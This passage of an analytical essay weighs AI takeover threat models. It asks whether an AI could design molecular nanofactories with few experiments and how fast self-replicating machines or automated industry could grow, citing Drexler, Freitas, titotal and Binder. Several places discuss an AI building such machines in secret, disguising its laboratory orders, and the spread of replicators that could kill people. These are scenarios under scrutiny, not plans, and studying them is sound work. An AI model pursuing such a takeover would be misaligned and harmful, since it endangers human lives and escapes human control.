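General relativity is their main example of what can be learned from old data. Einstein's theory already explained a drift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory got wrong, so careful physicists could be fairly sure of it before astronomers tested it during the eclipse of 1919. But Einstein was looking for one law, and a few precise measurements were enough to identify it. Engineers who want to build a molecular factory already have the law they need, quantum mechanics, but they don't know how thousands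 of particular tools, surfaces and impurities behave.

Engineers have also designed for several guesses at once, as when they prepared GPS satellites to keep time with or without Einstein's correction. This works well for one open question, but with five questions and ten possible answers to each, a device would have to cope with 100,000 combinations.

Researchers can also speed up the experiments. The Human Genome Project finished two years ahead of its fifteen-year schedule, and it did most of the mapping in its last two years, using better methods and equipment. AI systems might improve their equipment sooner than people did. But molecular manufacturing is still where the genome project was in its early years, before the good equipment existed.

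Engineers have sometimes worked out a technology long before anyone could build it. Epoch AI gives the example of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who calculated in 1903 that liquid fuel could carry a rocket into space, 41 years before a rocket first got there. Arthur C. Clarke anticipated communications satellites by about 19 years. Both cases support Drexler's idea that designs can accumulate before the tools exist, but they also show that much work can remain after a correct calculation.

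### Proteins as the leading case

Predicting the shapes of proteins is the best evidence that computers can replace laboratory work on molecules. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Measuring one shape in a laboratory can take months or years, but DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 can predict many of these shapes in minutes.

Yudkowsky has pointed out that his story needed less than AlphaFold achieved, because an AI system could choose a few artificial proteins whose folding was easy to predict instead of having to predict how every natural protein folds. He argues that people who now doubt that an AI could design molecular machines would, by the same reasoning, have ruled out AlphaFold in 2008.

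AlphaFold's success is a fair warning against calling a problem unsolvable because it looks complicated. But DeepMind trained AlphaFold on the results of earlier experiments, well over 100,000 protein shapes measured over about fifty years and collected in a public database. Nobody has a comparable library of diamondoid parts or of the reactions that would build them.

Designing a protein that does something new is a harder test than predicting a protein's shape. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported such a test with general-purpose models. 羅 (2026) described the procedure in a Taiwanese news report, *GPT設計蛋白質 35個測出結合訊號*. Researchers gave GPT-6.2 the structures of five target proteins and marked where a new protein should attach to each. The model wrote code to design the new protein's shape, then a specialised program supplied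 the amino-acid sequence and other programs chose the most promising candidates. The company Onava made 322 of these proteins and detected binding in 35 (10.9 per cent).

Eighteen of the hits were for one target, a protein involved in inflammation called IL-17A, and only one was for another, TrkA. GPT-6.2 did much better when it started from a protein that already worked. It rewrote the binding loops of six nanobodies, which are small relatives of antibodies, and 70 per cent of the 182 new versions bound their target.

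Specialised programs still do better than OpenAI's GPT-6 at designing small binding proteins from scratch. The makers of one such program, RFdiffusion, reported a 19 per cent success rate in their original paper, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026). Biohub (2026), a non-profit research organisation, reported rates of 36 to 88 per cent for small binders against five targets, after a computer search that took days. Only one of those targets was also in OpenAI's test, and some targets are much easier than others, so the rates are not strictly comparable.

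Drug discovery can tolerate designs that fail 89 per cent of the time. If each design has a 10.9 per cent chance of binding, testing 26 gives a 95 per cent chance of at least one success, and a laboratory can test that many proteins at once.

At the same rate, a machine with ten new parts that must all work the first time would succeed about once in four billion tries. Even at Biohub's best rate of 88 per cent, all ten parts would work only 28 per cent of the time. But if the designer can test the parts separately, a single round of 460 tests, with 46 candidates for each part, gives about a 95 per cent chance of finding a working version of all ten.

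So a designer at GPT-6.2's level could not expect a working machine from a single laboratory order, but it might need few rounds of testing to get good parts. Those parts would still have to work together. Binding is also a modest goal, because the protein only has to stick to something, while a part in a molecular factory would have to repeat a precise action many times in coordination with the parts around it. As 羅 notes, the tests did not establish whether the proteins are stable, stick only to their targets, or have any biological effect.

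### Problems that a computer can check

AI advanced much faster in mathematics during 2026. AI systems wrote many of their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In cryptography, Anthropic reported in July that a Claude model had worked with one researcher for 60 hours and found a serious weakness in HAWK, a digital signature scheme that had survived two years of expert review.

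This speed is possible partly because a computer can reject a wrong step in a proof almost immediately, and the AI system can then try another. The system can fail millions of times before reaching a result, without using any material or waiting for a delivery.

Chemistry has no equally good checker. Programs trained on past experiments can quickly predict whether a design will work, but OpenAI used such programs to choose its 322 candidates, and 287 still showed no binding. Higher scores on computer tests may not mean that more designs will work. 凤凰网 reports that a newer internal OpenAI model scored 43.7 per cent on a benchmark for designing proteins around a given feature, against 27.8 per cent for RFdiffusion, but laboratory tests have yet to confirm the advantage.

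A simulation based on quantum mechanics can, in principle, check a design unlike anything in the data, but it takes a lot of computing. If it takes too much, the designer has to make the design and test it, which takes hours or weeks and can mislead if the sample is contaminated.

### The cost of simulating a reaction

A computational physicist who writes online as titotal has argued that simulation cannot replace most of the experiments. The Schrödinger equation governs chemistry, but physicists can solve it exactly only for very small systems because every electron affects every other.

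A computer that describes space as a grid with K points in each direction has to store about K^(3N) numbers to represent N electrons exactly. One unit of table salt (NaCl) has 28 electrons, so even a coarse grid with K = 10 would require 10^84 numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

Scientists therefore use approximations. The table shows how computing time usually grows with the number of electrons, N, for three of them. For a given material, N is proportional to the number of atoms.

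| Method | Cost grows with | Twice as many atoms | Ten times as many atoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple density functional theory | N^3 | 8 times the computing | 1,000 times |
| GW, often used for electrons in solids | N^4 | 16 times | 10,000 times |
| Coupled cluster, often used for accurate reaction energies | N^7 | 128 times | 10 million times |

If a calculation's running time grows as the seventh power of the number of atoms, and it takes an hour on 20 atoms, it takes 128 hours on 40 atoms, or just over five days. On 80 atoms it takes nearly two years, and on 160 atoms about 240 years. A computer a thousand times as powerful could handle only 2.7 times as many atoms in the same time, so finding a better method helps far more than buying more chips.

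The methods that need less computation make larger errors. One of titotal's examples is the band gap, the range of energies that electrons in a material cannot have, which determines properties such as the colour of an LED. Simple density functional theory often gets it wrong by a factor of two or more. In a 2006 comparison, the most accurate form of GW still missed the band gap of diamond by 8 per cent.

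The head of a company trying to build molecular nanotechnology has described the same trouble with reactions. The executive wrote that simulations take days or weeks and that experiments still seldom match them. Some reaction sequences that Freitas and Merkle had worked out with methods that need less computation failed in the laboratory. The executive thought that only seventh-power methods would be accurate enough for mechanosynthesis, and that they could handle nothing bigger than helium.

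The remark about helium was an exaggeration. Chemists routinely use these methods on molecules of a dozen or more atoms, and versions that treat distant electrons more roughly can handle hundreds. The errors of the faster methods are a more serious objection, because a small error in the calculated energy can reverse a prediction about whether a tool will leave its atoms on a surface or pull them off.

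But a designer does not have to simulate a whole factory in this detail. Electronic engineers model the physics of a single transistor closely, then treat it as a component with known behaviour when they design a circuit. An AI system could do the same with a limited set of reactions and standard parts. The company's head accepts much of this for gears and arms. If these parts are large and stiff enough that no bonds break, methods that need little computing power are accurate enough, and AI could greatly speed up the design work. The hardest calculations are then those for reactions at the tip of a tool, which may involve only tens of atoms.

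A new circuit board often works the first time because manufacturers have exhaustively measured the transistors it uses. The equivalent parts for a nanofactory don't exist yet, so nobody has been able to measure them.

Machine learning could also speed up simulation. Researchers train programs on the results of slow calculations, then use the programs to estimate the results of other calculations much faster. One such program was trained only on crystals but also worked well for liquids and gases. An AI system could check such a program on new reactions by running a few accurate calculations. That would catch many of the program's errors, but it wouldn't reveal whether the real surface differed from the simulated one.

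### Facts that calculation cannot supply

Even a perfect solution of the Schrödinger equation would not give the exact band gap of a particular piece of silicon, titotal argues, because the band gap depends on which impurities the silicon contains and on its temperature and pressure.

Much of the difficulty in the laboratory has been of this sort. For example, slow tip repairs ended Moriarty's work on diamond. A stray molecule or a badly prepared sample can also ruin an experiment, and finding the cause may take longer than the experiment did. An AI system could read every published paper, but some papers leave out a necessary step or report results that nobody can repeat. The system might spot suspicious papers by comparing them, but it could not be sure which to believe without trying the experiments.

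The company's head compared the problem to guessing how many fingers someone is holding up behind their back, which a billion years of thought would not reveal. The comparison fits the state of a particular tip or the dirt in a particular vacuum chamber, but is much less apt for two known molecules in a vacuum, whose reaction follows from an established equation.

Good design can also remove some of the uncertainty. CBN's purpose-made tools avoid the problem of the unknown tip. A more capable designer might find many such tricks, and that possibility is a better reason to expect fast progress than the hope of simulating everything.

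Someone still has to supply the equipment. The company's head wrote that no laboratory was doing the relevant research or could start without years of preparation. CBN's papers have since shown that at least one laboratory is well equipped for it. But an AI system that needed a thousand such laboratories would have to wait for people or robots to build the microscopes, vacuum chambers and cooling systems.

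### A billion years of thought

The most probing reply to the company's head was a thought experiment about 10,000 of the best human scientists and engineers. They have perfect memories, a billion years to think and 10^30 computer operations for simulations, but can do essentially no useful experiments. Could they design molecular nanotechnology that worked the first time? The person who proposed this put the chance at about 40 per cent, while the company's head answered "No, absolutely not".

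The company's head thought the budget of 10^30 operations was absurd because the largest supercomputer of the time would have needed about 30,000 years to perform them. It is less absurd now because a million of Nvidia's B200 chips could do the work in about seven years, though at eight-bit precision, which is too coarse for most accurate chemistry.

The proposer added that such a team, given films and books from 1900, could probably have invented aeroplanes and rockets without a single test, by making everything far stronger than necessary. The company's head objected that these examples are chosen with hindsight, because people already know that aeroplanes and rockets can be built and work, and nobody knows that about a nanofactory. The examples are also a poor guide to chemistry. An engineer can make a wing twice as thick to be safe, but a reaction that can go either of two ways may have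 no such margin.

Both sides were guessing, but the thought experiment shows that they disagree about what kind of knowledge is missing. Enough thought might supply knowledge that follows from known laws, but thought alone can't supply knowledge about particular materials and equipment. Molecular manufacturing requires both kinds, so a design made without any experiments seems unlikely to work. A design made with far fewer experiments than people would need is much more plausible.

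In another exchange, a reader asked titotal to suppose that a million superintelligences could experiment openly with the help of an obedient nation. The reader guessed that they had about a 50 per cent chance of building some kind of powerful nanofactory within a few years, but only about a 5 per cent chance that it would be diamondoid. Titotal thought that relying on human laboratory workers would limit the AI systems to a human pace, and that replacing those workers would first require automated laboratories, which would probably take years to build. The reader thought that a determined nation could build them in one or two years.

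Nobody knows how much research is needed, so the reader also suggested giving each tenfold increase over past human effort, say, a 5 per cent chance of being enough if the smaller increases were not. On that assumption, a millionfold increase has only a 26 per cent chance of success, and the chance doesn't reach 50 per cent until the increase is more than ten trillionfold. But the 5 per cent was only an illustration. With 11 per cent, a millionfold increase would have an even chance, so the result depends mostly on the percentage assumed.

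### Robots and successive experiments

In a "self-driving" laboratory, software chooses the experiments, robots carry them out, and the software uses the results to choose the next ones. In 2025 a group at North Carolina State University built one that varies the conditions of a reaction continuously as the chemicals flow through it. It collected at least ten times as much data in the same time as the earlier method, which had to wait for each reaction to finish. Early in 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory to look for cheaper ways of making proteins outside cells. The system tested more than 36,000 mixtures in six rounds and cut the cost by 40 per cent.

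Protein designers have also shortened their cycles. In 2025 the makers of one AI model found antibodies for about half of their targets by testing at most a few dozen designs per target, which reduced the laboratory work to weeks.

Laboratory robots are good at moving small amounts of liquid between hundreds of wells. The most precise mechanosynthesis happens in a vacuum at 4 kelvin, one microscope at a time, and no automated laboratory comes close to running thousands of such experiments at once. Today's robots would therefore help the protein or DNA route to a nanofactory much sooner than the microscope route.

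Suppose that bootstrapping takes 200 experiments, each of which depends on the result of the one before, and that each takes three days. Together they take 600 days, or about 20 months, however fast the designer thinks. A human team that spent four days thinking between experiments would need almost four years. Instant thought would therefore make the project only 2.3 times as fast. Changes to the experiments themselves matter more:

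| What changes | Successive rounds | Time per round | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 200 | 3 days | 20 months |
| Parallel tests settle ten steps in each round | 20 | 3 days | 2 months |
| Robots shorten each round | 200 | 6 hours | 50 days |
| Both | 20 | 6 hours | 5 days |
| Robots shorten most rounds, but 20 need a chemical that takes three weeks to make | 200 | 6 hours or 21 days | 15 months |
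| The project needs ten times as many experiments | 2,000 | 3 days | 16 years |

Testing in parallel can take many more experiments than testing in sequence. If each experiment has two possible results, and the result determines the next experiment, settling ten steps at once takes 1,023 experiments instead of ten, because they have to cover every possible path. The Ginkgo laboratory averaged about 6,000 tests a round, enough to settle 12 steps this way. A designer that could predict most of the results would need far fewer. But experiments can't run in parallel when one uses something that another made. For example, if only the first stage of a molecular factory can build the second, nobody can test the two stages in parallel.

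Five days is therefore unrealistic unless nearly every step is quick, needs no new equipment and can be tested in large batches. The row with the slow chemicals is probably closer to the truth, because a few slow steps can take up most of the time. If the work requires hundreds of experiments, an AI system with open access to many good laboratories might finish in a year or a few years. If it requires thousands, and many must be done in order, it could take decades at today's speed of testing. Secrecy would slow the work, since the AI system could use fewer laboratories and would have to disguise its orders.

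Nobody has a good estimate of that number. Epoch AI complained in July 2026 that forecasters had thought hard about how capable AI might become but very little about how hard particular technologies would be to develop. It suggested that researchers define a technology exactly, assume a number of AI workers with a given speed and equipment, and estimate how long they would need to develop it. If a billion AI systems as good as the best human experts could build a nanofactory in a few years, more intelligent ones could too, even if nobody can predict how. A finding that the billion systems could not do it would be less conclusive, because more intelligent systems might need fewer experiments.

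## How fast machines could copy themselves

A first nanofactory would change little unless it could quickly make more nanofactories. The scenario's fourth assumption is that self-copying machines multiply fast enough to outgrow human industry. Serious estimates of their doubling time range from less than two minutes to a little over two years. The shortest are for molecular machines that nobody has built, and the longest are for robots working in factories much like today's.

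### A copy every 1,000 seconds

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reprints the best-known fast estimate, from Drexler's *Engines of Creation*. Drexler began with a robot arm of about a million atoms. He added several more arms, a tape reader, chemical processors and a simple computer of roughly 100 million atoms, which brought the total to less than 150 million. To leave a wide margin for error, he assumed a billion atoms. Placing a million atoms a second, such a machine would copy itself in 1,000 seconds.

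Two machines would then build two more, four would build four, and so on. In ten hours, 36 doublings would turn one replicator into more than 68 billion, which together would weigh about a milligram. If they kept doubling, they would weigh a tonne in less than a day and outweigh the Earth in less than two.

Drexler pointed out that the replicators would run out of chemicals long before that. They float in a liquid that supplies fuel and exactly the right molecules, so the 1,000 seconds covers only the final assembly. It leaves out finding, purifying and delivering those materials, which is most of the work in any real industry.

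The estimate also leaves out power. In *Nanosystems*, Drexler estimated that making a kilogram of product would typically release about 100 million joules of heat. A tonne of replicators that doubled every 1,000 seconds would therefore need about 100 megawatts. Even with perfect efficiency, all the sunlight reaching Earth could power fewer than two billion tonnes of them at that rate.

### Robots before nanotechnology

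*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, was published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. It describes a three-stage process that ends with molecular machines.

AI systems begin by directing human workers, who wear cameras and microphones so that the AI can tell them how to do their jobs better. Davidson and Hadshar guess that this could raise physical output about tenfold: twofold from better individual work, threefold from better-run companies, and twofold from office workers moving into manual jobs. This gain is one-off because the supply of people soon runs out. The threefold gain looks too high, since it comes from comparing the best companies with average ones. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), later attributed only about a third of the productivity gap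 between factories to things that AI could fix, such as poor management.

Robots then replace the workers, and robot factories build more robot factories. Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double in about a year at first, compared with six years for the most recent doubling. One of their arguments is that American manufacturers add value each year equal to about half the worth of their physical capital. At that rate they could replace all their capital in two years, or sooner if AI ran the factories day and night. The other is that a $100,000 robot doing $240,000 worth of work a year would pay for itself in five months. Including the cost of building new factories lengthens that to between one and two years, and cheaper design and management shortens it again.

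Nanotechnology comes last. Smaller machines work faster, so designers have a reason to keep shrinking them. Davidson and Hadshar estimated how fast machines could eventually copy themselves by looking at how fast living things multiply. Fruitflies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. Some bacteria take only hours, but they may be too simple to build complicated machines. They therefore suggest that the shortest doubling time for machines would be days or weeks.

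But flies and rats eat food that other organisms have made. Like Drexler's replicator in its bottle, they show how quickly something complicated can assemble itself from ready-made ingredients, but a self-sufficient industry would also have to produce the ingredients. Some algae come closer, since they live on sunlight and simple chemicals and double every few hours, but they do not generate electricity or build anything that an industry could use.

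Davidson and Hadshar also extrapolated from how costs fall as production rises. They found that if the number of robots grew from 100,000 to 100 trillion, the doubling time would fall to a few days, a few hours or less than a second, depending on how quickly costs fell. The last result is absurd, which suggests such trends cannot hold over a billionfold increase. Davidson has since discussed the case for weekly doublings with the philosopher Will MacAskill, in Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*.

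### An economy that builds its own workers

Binder's 2026 series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, gives a far more detailed estimate of how fast industry could grow with its present methods if robots and AI systems did all the work.

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) explained that workers are the one thing industry needs but cannot manufacture. Building many more factories today would be of little use, because nobody would be available to staff them. Americans therefore consume about four-fifths of what they produce and use most of the rest to replace worn-out equipment. If factories could also make workers, all output could go into making more factories, machines and robots.

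To find out how fast this could happen, Binder used input-output tables, which list what every industry buys from every other. One entry might be the value of the electricity used to make a dollar's worth of aluminium. The US government compiles the tables from a survey of businesses, and the latest full set covers about 400 industries in 2017. Other official figures cover the buildings and equipment each industry holds and how fast they wear out.

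If people consume nothing and the economy does not trade, its output has three uses:

x = A × x + D × x + g × B × x

Here x lists how much each industry produces in a year. A × x is the steel, electricity and other inputs that industries use up in production. D × x replaces capital that has worn out. B × x is all the capital needed to produce x, so an economy growing at rate g has to add g × B × x each year. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the largest possible g and the mix of industries that achieves it.

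The calculation is simple if there is only one industry. Suppose a dollar of yearly output uses up 50 cents' worth of materials, wears out 10 cents' worth of machinery, and requires 60 cents' worth of machinery in total. That leaves 40 cents to invest in more machinery, so the stock of machinery grows at a continuous rate of 0.4/0.6, or 67 per cent a year, and doubles in a little over a year.

Binder added the cost of replacing human workers. A $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of people paid $30 an hour would earn back its price in six weeks. He based the AI's computing needs on a rough estimate of how much computing the human brain does, which could be off by a factor of about a hundred in either direction. But when he made both robots and computing ten times as expensive, the doubling time rose only from 11 months to 18.

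The table gives doubling times in months, calculated from Binder's growth rates. Each row adds an assumption to the ones above it.

| Assumption | Factories run day and night, with normal stoppages | Every machine runs every hour of the year |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 10 | 6 |
| Robots and computers replace workers at a cost | 11 | 7 |
| Mining and energy need twice as much capital | 12 | 7 |
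| New equipment takes a month to come into use, new buildings six | 14 | 9 |
| People consume part of the output | 26 | 15 |

An automated economy would therefore double roughly every year if it reinvested nearly everything it produced, even with no new technology beyond the AI and robots.

Input-output analysis has a good record. In 1945 its inventor, the economist Wassily Leontief, used it to predict how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and he was right to within a couple of percentage points. But the shift from today's economy to Binder's would be much larger than the change in the American economy between 1945 and 1950. Machinery would grow from about 1 per cent of output to 17 per cent, and construction from 5 per cent to nearly 20. A broad category like machinery may also include a few specialised products, such as the machines that print computer chips, that are much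 harder than average to make in large numbers.

### A slow start, then delays

The present economy makes far too few machine tools to start growing at full speed. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder modelled the transition to full-speed growth without letting people's consumption fall below today's level. He measured progress by the output of utilities, mainly electricity. If the economy reinvested up to half its output and new capital took six months to come into use, utility output would double in 4.3 years and double again in another 2.3. Output of machinery and metals would double within months, because the country makes so little of them now.

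Delays slow growth because a half-built factory produces nothing while the rest of the economy expands. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* includes a simple model of this. Let k be the growth rate if new capital worked immediately, and T the time it takes to come into use. The actual growth rate g is then the solution of

g = k × e^(−g × T)

If k is 0.79 a year and T is six months, g is 0.59 a year, so the doubling time rises from about 11 months to 14. If better machines made k ten times larger, the economy would grow only about four times as fast, doubling every three and a half months. The faster an economy grows, the more it gains from shortening delays and the less from improving its machines. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, but most factories take one or two years.

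Energy is a bigger problem. Binder estimates that building the capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the world's oil. Coal could support much more growth, but burning it would be catastrophic for the climate. Switching to electricity, at the costs expected for 2030, would raise the doubling time from 11 months to about 17 with nuclear power, or about 18 with solar panels and batteries. Neither figure includes construction delays, and the solar figure assumes only four hours of battery storage, too little to keep a factory running all night.

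Other changes would speed growth up. Robots do not need offices, canteens or cars with seats. Building a machine to last 30 years also makes no sense if the economy will have grown a billionfold by then, so cheaper, flimsier machines would be better. Some old methods would become attractive again, such as those of a 1947 steel mill, which needed many more workers than a modern one but less machinery per tonne of steel. Binder thinks such changes could cut the doubling time to four to eight months, though he is less sure of the savings from flimsier machines than of those from removing offices.

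A reader who described himself as an engineer suggested going further by making everything smaller. He argued that most industrial processes run five times as fast at a fifth of the size, so a miniature economy could double in about five weeks. Drexler relied on the same scaling law, but the reader applied it to machines that engineers already know how to make. His estimate was crude, and he noted that ovens and electric motors do not follow the law, but it shows that there is a wide range of possible sizes and speeds between ordinary factories and molecular ones.

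### Power plants that repay their energy in days

Binder also asked how fast the energy supply could grow with better technology. The limit is the energy payback time, which is how long a plant takes to generate as much energy as it took to build. If a solar plant has a payback time of ten days and all its output goes into building more plants, capacity grows by a tenth a day, compounding continuously, and doubles in about a week.

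Today's large solar installations take about a year to generate as much energy as was used to build them. Most of their weight helps them survive 25 years outdoors, but a fast-growing economy would not need panels that last so long. Binder designed a panel to last one year. It is a plastic film less than a tenth of a millimetre thick, which workers or robots would unroll over the ground and fix with steel staples. It contains two extremely thin layers of perovskite, a crystal that absorbs light very well. Batteries containing iron ore store electricity for the night, and aluminium cables carry electricity up to 1,000 kilometres.

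The whole system would generate as much energy as it took to build in about ten days, which would allow it to double in seven. This leaves out the energy needed to build the smelters, factories and trucks that produce it. In a slow-growing economy that energy hardly matters, because it is spread over decades of output. In a fast-growing one, most smelters are new, so it is spread over much less. Including it raises the doubling time to 13 days, and allowing for the time needed to build the factories and process the materials raises it to 16. Binder tried versions with and without batteries and long cables, and added up to 12 days of delay at each step of the supply chain. The doubling time stayed between about ten days and a month.

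These limits apply only to the growth of energy supply. Robots and computer chips have longer supply chains and may well take longer to double. Nobody has built the system, and engineers have tested one of its battery materials for only hundreds of hours. But the energy needed to build it is spread over dozens of materials and parts, so a mistake about one of them would not change the estimate much.

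Molecular manufacturing would improve on this less than one might expect. Batteries store energy in chemical bonds no matter how precisely they are built, and long cables need a lot of metal. Binder estimates that a nanotechnological industry that stored power overnight and sent it across a country would still take weeks to double. An industry that used sunlight where and when it arrived could avoid most of this storage and cabling. The thickness of its solar collectors would then limit how fast it could grow, and Binder could not rule out doublings every several days.

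### Forty doublings

Growing from one tonne to a trillion tonnes takes 40 doublings. A trillion tonnes is roughly the mass of everything that people have built.

| Estimate | Doubling time | 1,000 times larger | A trillion times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler's replicator | 1,000 seconds | 3 hours | 11 hours |
| Binder's minimal solar system | 16 days | 5 months | 21 months |
| Rats in good conditions | 6 weeks | 14 months | 4.6 years |
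| Automated factories with improved methods | 6 months | 5 years | 20 years |
| Automated factories with 2017 methods | 1 year | 10 years | 40 years |

Nothing on Earth could grow a trillionfold in 11 hours, because at 100 million joules per kilogram, the last doubling alone would require about 300 times as much power as the planet receives from the Sun. The other rows assume that the doubling time stays constant, which is also doubtful once the machines start to run short of land or overheat the planet.

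The assumption of a one-tonne start fits a nanofactory that someone has built in secret. A robot industry would start with existing mines, power stations and factories, so it would need only ten doublings to grow to about a thousand times the size of present industry.

### Grey goo

Drexler's warning about artificial bacteria that eat the living world led to the first careful estimate of how fast this could happen. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) began with a replicator of 70 million atoms that copies itself in 100 seconds. If nothing held it back, its descendants would use up the carbon in all living things in a little over two hours.

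Travel time would limit how fast replicators could spread. Drifting on the wind at ten metres a second, they would take about a month to spread around the world from one place, though an attacker who released them in a million places could cut that to 40 minutes. They might also run short of sulphur, which makes up at least 3.6 per cent of the molecular machines that Freitas looked at but only 0.2 per cent of the human body. That could slow copying by a factor of up to 41, unless the designer found a way to use less.

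Heat is harder to avoid. Freitas used Drexler's figure of 100 million joules per kilogram and compared the heat from the last round of copying with what the Earth can radiate into space. To warm the surface by no more than about 4°C, the replicators would need about 20 months. Faster copying would produce more warming and be easier to notice. He concluded that people watching for this heat could detect the replicators early enough to deploy defences.

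The figure of 20 months is probably too long. Freitas based the energy requirement on the entire mass of living things, but by his own estimate less than a quarter of that mass could become replicators. If only the replicators built in the last doubling are counted, that doubling takes about ten weeks. The limit also depends on how much heat the replicators can withstand. If they kept copying themselves until the surface reached the boiling point of water, the final doubling would take about 12 days even on his figures. Heat would therefore make a secret plague much slower, but it would not stop an open one from killing everybody.

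Freitas also considered dust that floats in the air and runs on sunlight. A speck a thousandth of a millimetre across might copy itself in about 10,000 seconds, or just under three hours. This is much faster than Binder's several days, because the dust produces only copies of itself and needs no weatherproof panels, cables or batteries. The designer would have to build it almost entirely from carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen, which Freitas thought would be very difficult.

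He thought it highly unlikely that anybody would create such replicators by accident, since a machine that can digest every kind of living matter would take long and deliberate work. Freitas and Merkle wrote in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that effective countermeasures should be feasible but would take significant effort to develop and deploy. A society that had not yet built these countermeasures would gain little from an early warning.

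### Heat from ordinary growth

A robot economy would face the same problem more slowly. Nearly all the energy that people use ends up as heat. The world uses about 18 terawatts (trillion watts), mostly from fuels. After six doublings, it would use about 1,150 terawatts, or 2.3 watts for every square metre of the Earth's surface.

Freitas's simple heat balance, which ignores greenhouse gases, gives a warming of about half a degree. The real warming would be greater, because warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps heat. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere adds nearly 4 watts per square metre and eventually warms the planet by about 3°C, so 2.3 watts per square metre should eventually warm it by nearly 2°C, on top of any warming from carbon dioxide. At one doubling a year, energy use would reach that level in six years. Four more doublings would produce 16 times as much heat,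 and even the simple balance then gives about 7°C. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024) follows the same process on Earth-like planets whose energy use grows exponentially, until they lose their liquid water.

Solar power avoids much of this heating, because the ground would have absorbed a lot of the sunlight anyway, but it takes up land. If Binder's panels covered all the land on Earth, they would supply about 6,000 terawatts, a little more than eight doublings from today's energy use. People would lose their farmland well before the last doubling. 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)* describes waste heat as the hardest of Earth's limits to engineer around, and one that eventually creates pressure to move industry into space.

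These limits would protect the planet from unlimited growth, but they leave room for industry to become a hundred times larger than it is now, so they would not protect people.

### Why it might not happen

On the podcast Hear This Idea (2024), the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu defined explosive growth as about ten times the rate at which the richest economies have grown, or roughly 30 per cent a year. At that rate, an economy doubles in about two years and eight months. Even Binder's slowest case in the table is faster, so his critics mostly dispute his assumptions rather than his arithmetic.

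Some work may resist automation. The economists Jones and Tonetti treat production as a chain with weak links. Every task is essential, so the slowest ones keep total output finite even if others are done in infinite amounts. Binder replies that people would move into whatever jobs remained. If one task in 20 still needed humans, the whole workforce could do it, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran out of people. That is a little over four doublings, by which time he expects machines to have learned the remaining tasks. His answer works less well if most people can't learn those jobs because they require rare skills, such as repairing the machines that make chips.

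The two sides also measure different things. Binder counts physical output, such as steel, electricity and machines, and does not convert it into national income. If robots made a thousand times as many machines but people still wanted human nurses and singers, economists could correctly report modest growth in the value of what people consume.

Companies often take many years to adopt a new technology. Binder thinks this would postpone an industrial explosion by a few years but not prevent it, because a small automated sector can outgrow the rest of the economy. In his simplified model, total output doubled in about five years when investors put 13 per cent of national income into such a sector, and in about 12 years when they put in 0.1 per cent. He considers a few years of delay negligible compared with the uncertainty about when human-level AI will arrive, but those years could matter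 a great deal to people trying to prepare.

Governments could also forbid it. In Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, a summary of an interview with him, Binder expects roughly annual doubling even under heavy regulation. That may be right if regulation only causes delays. When he assumed that buildings took two years to come into use and equipment six months, the doubling time was still about 18 months. A ban would be different, but Binder argues that bans would fail because any country that allowed the robots would soon be far richer and better armed than its neighbours. Countries have given up profitable technologies before, including nuclear power, but none of those would have let a rival double its industry every year or two. His argument is strongest if several countries can build the robots, and weaker if they all depend on chips from a few factories that governments could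 control.

Raw materials are a smaller obstacle. Binder found that poorer ores would slow growth only slightly, because mining makes up about 1 per cent of output. The solar panels he considered would use up the known reserves of iodine and caesium at about 100 terawatts, but iodine is also present in seawater, and he expects designs without caesium to be possible. Tin would run short at about ten times that scale.

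People might not want so many things. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, which is between three and four doublings. After that, growth would continue only if somebody had a reason to keep building, and he expects competition to provide one. If two equal countries could each grow at 80 per cent a year, and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would produce about twice as much after two years.

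Vasco Grilo made the broadest criticism when he shared the interview online. In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Grilo (2026) wrote that Binder's work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but reveals very little about how likely it is. This is correct, because Binder calculated only a maximum speed and assumed that machines can do all the work. But the calculation does narrow the disagreement. As Binder points out, economists who expect slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation will not happen. They may be right, but if full automation does happen, input-output tables offer little support for their view.

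### Whether growth needs molecular machines

Even without molecular manufacturing, industry could grow faster than human institutions can respond. If it doubled every year, it would grow 32-fold during a government's five-year term. Negotiating a treaty or approving a new power line can take more than five years. Even if industry doubled only every two years, it would grow 32-fold in a decade.

People would at least see the construction, and electricity output would probably take about four years to double the first time. Governments would have that time to decide who owned the machines and how much land the machines could take. Governments might not use the time well, since those who profited from the growth would want it to continue.

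A takeover within months would require something faster than ordinary factories, such as molecular manufacturing, or Binder's disposable solar panels combined with equally fast production of robots and chips. Only molecular manufacturing would let a stock of machines small enough to hide in a laboratory grow to the size of world industry in a year or two.

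## How people could lose their place without being attacked

Binder estimates that an economy that doubled every year could make everyone as rich as a wealthy American within about a decade of full automation. Whether it would depends on the scenario's fifth assumption, that whoever or whatever controls the machines does not keep a place for humans in the future. In the takeover stories, an AI system kills people deliberately. But people could also lose their place peacefully, if nobody with power needed them and machines could make more profitable use of the land and energy that people live on.

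### Why governments and employers have needed people

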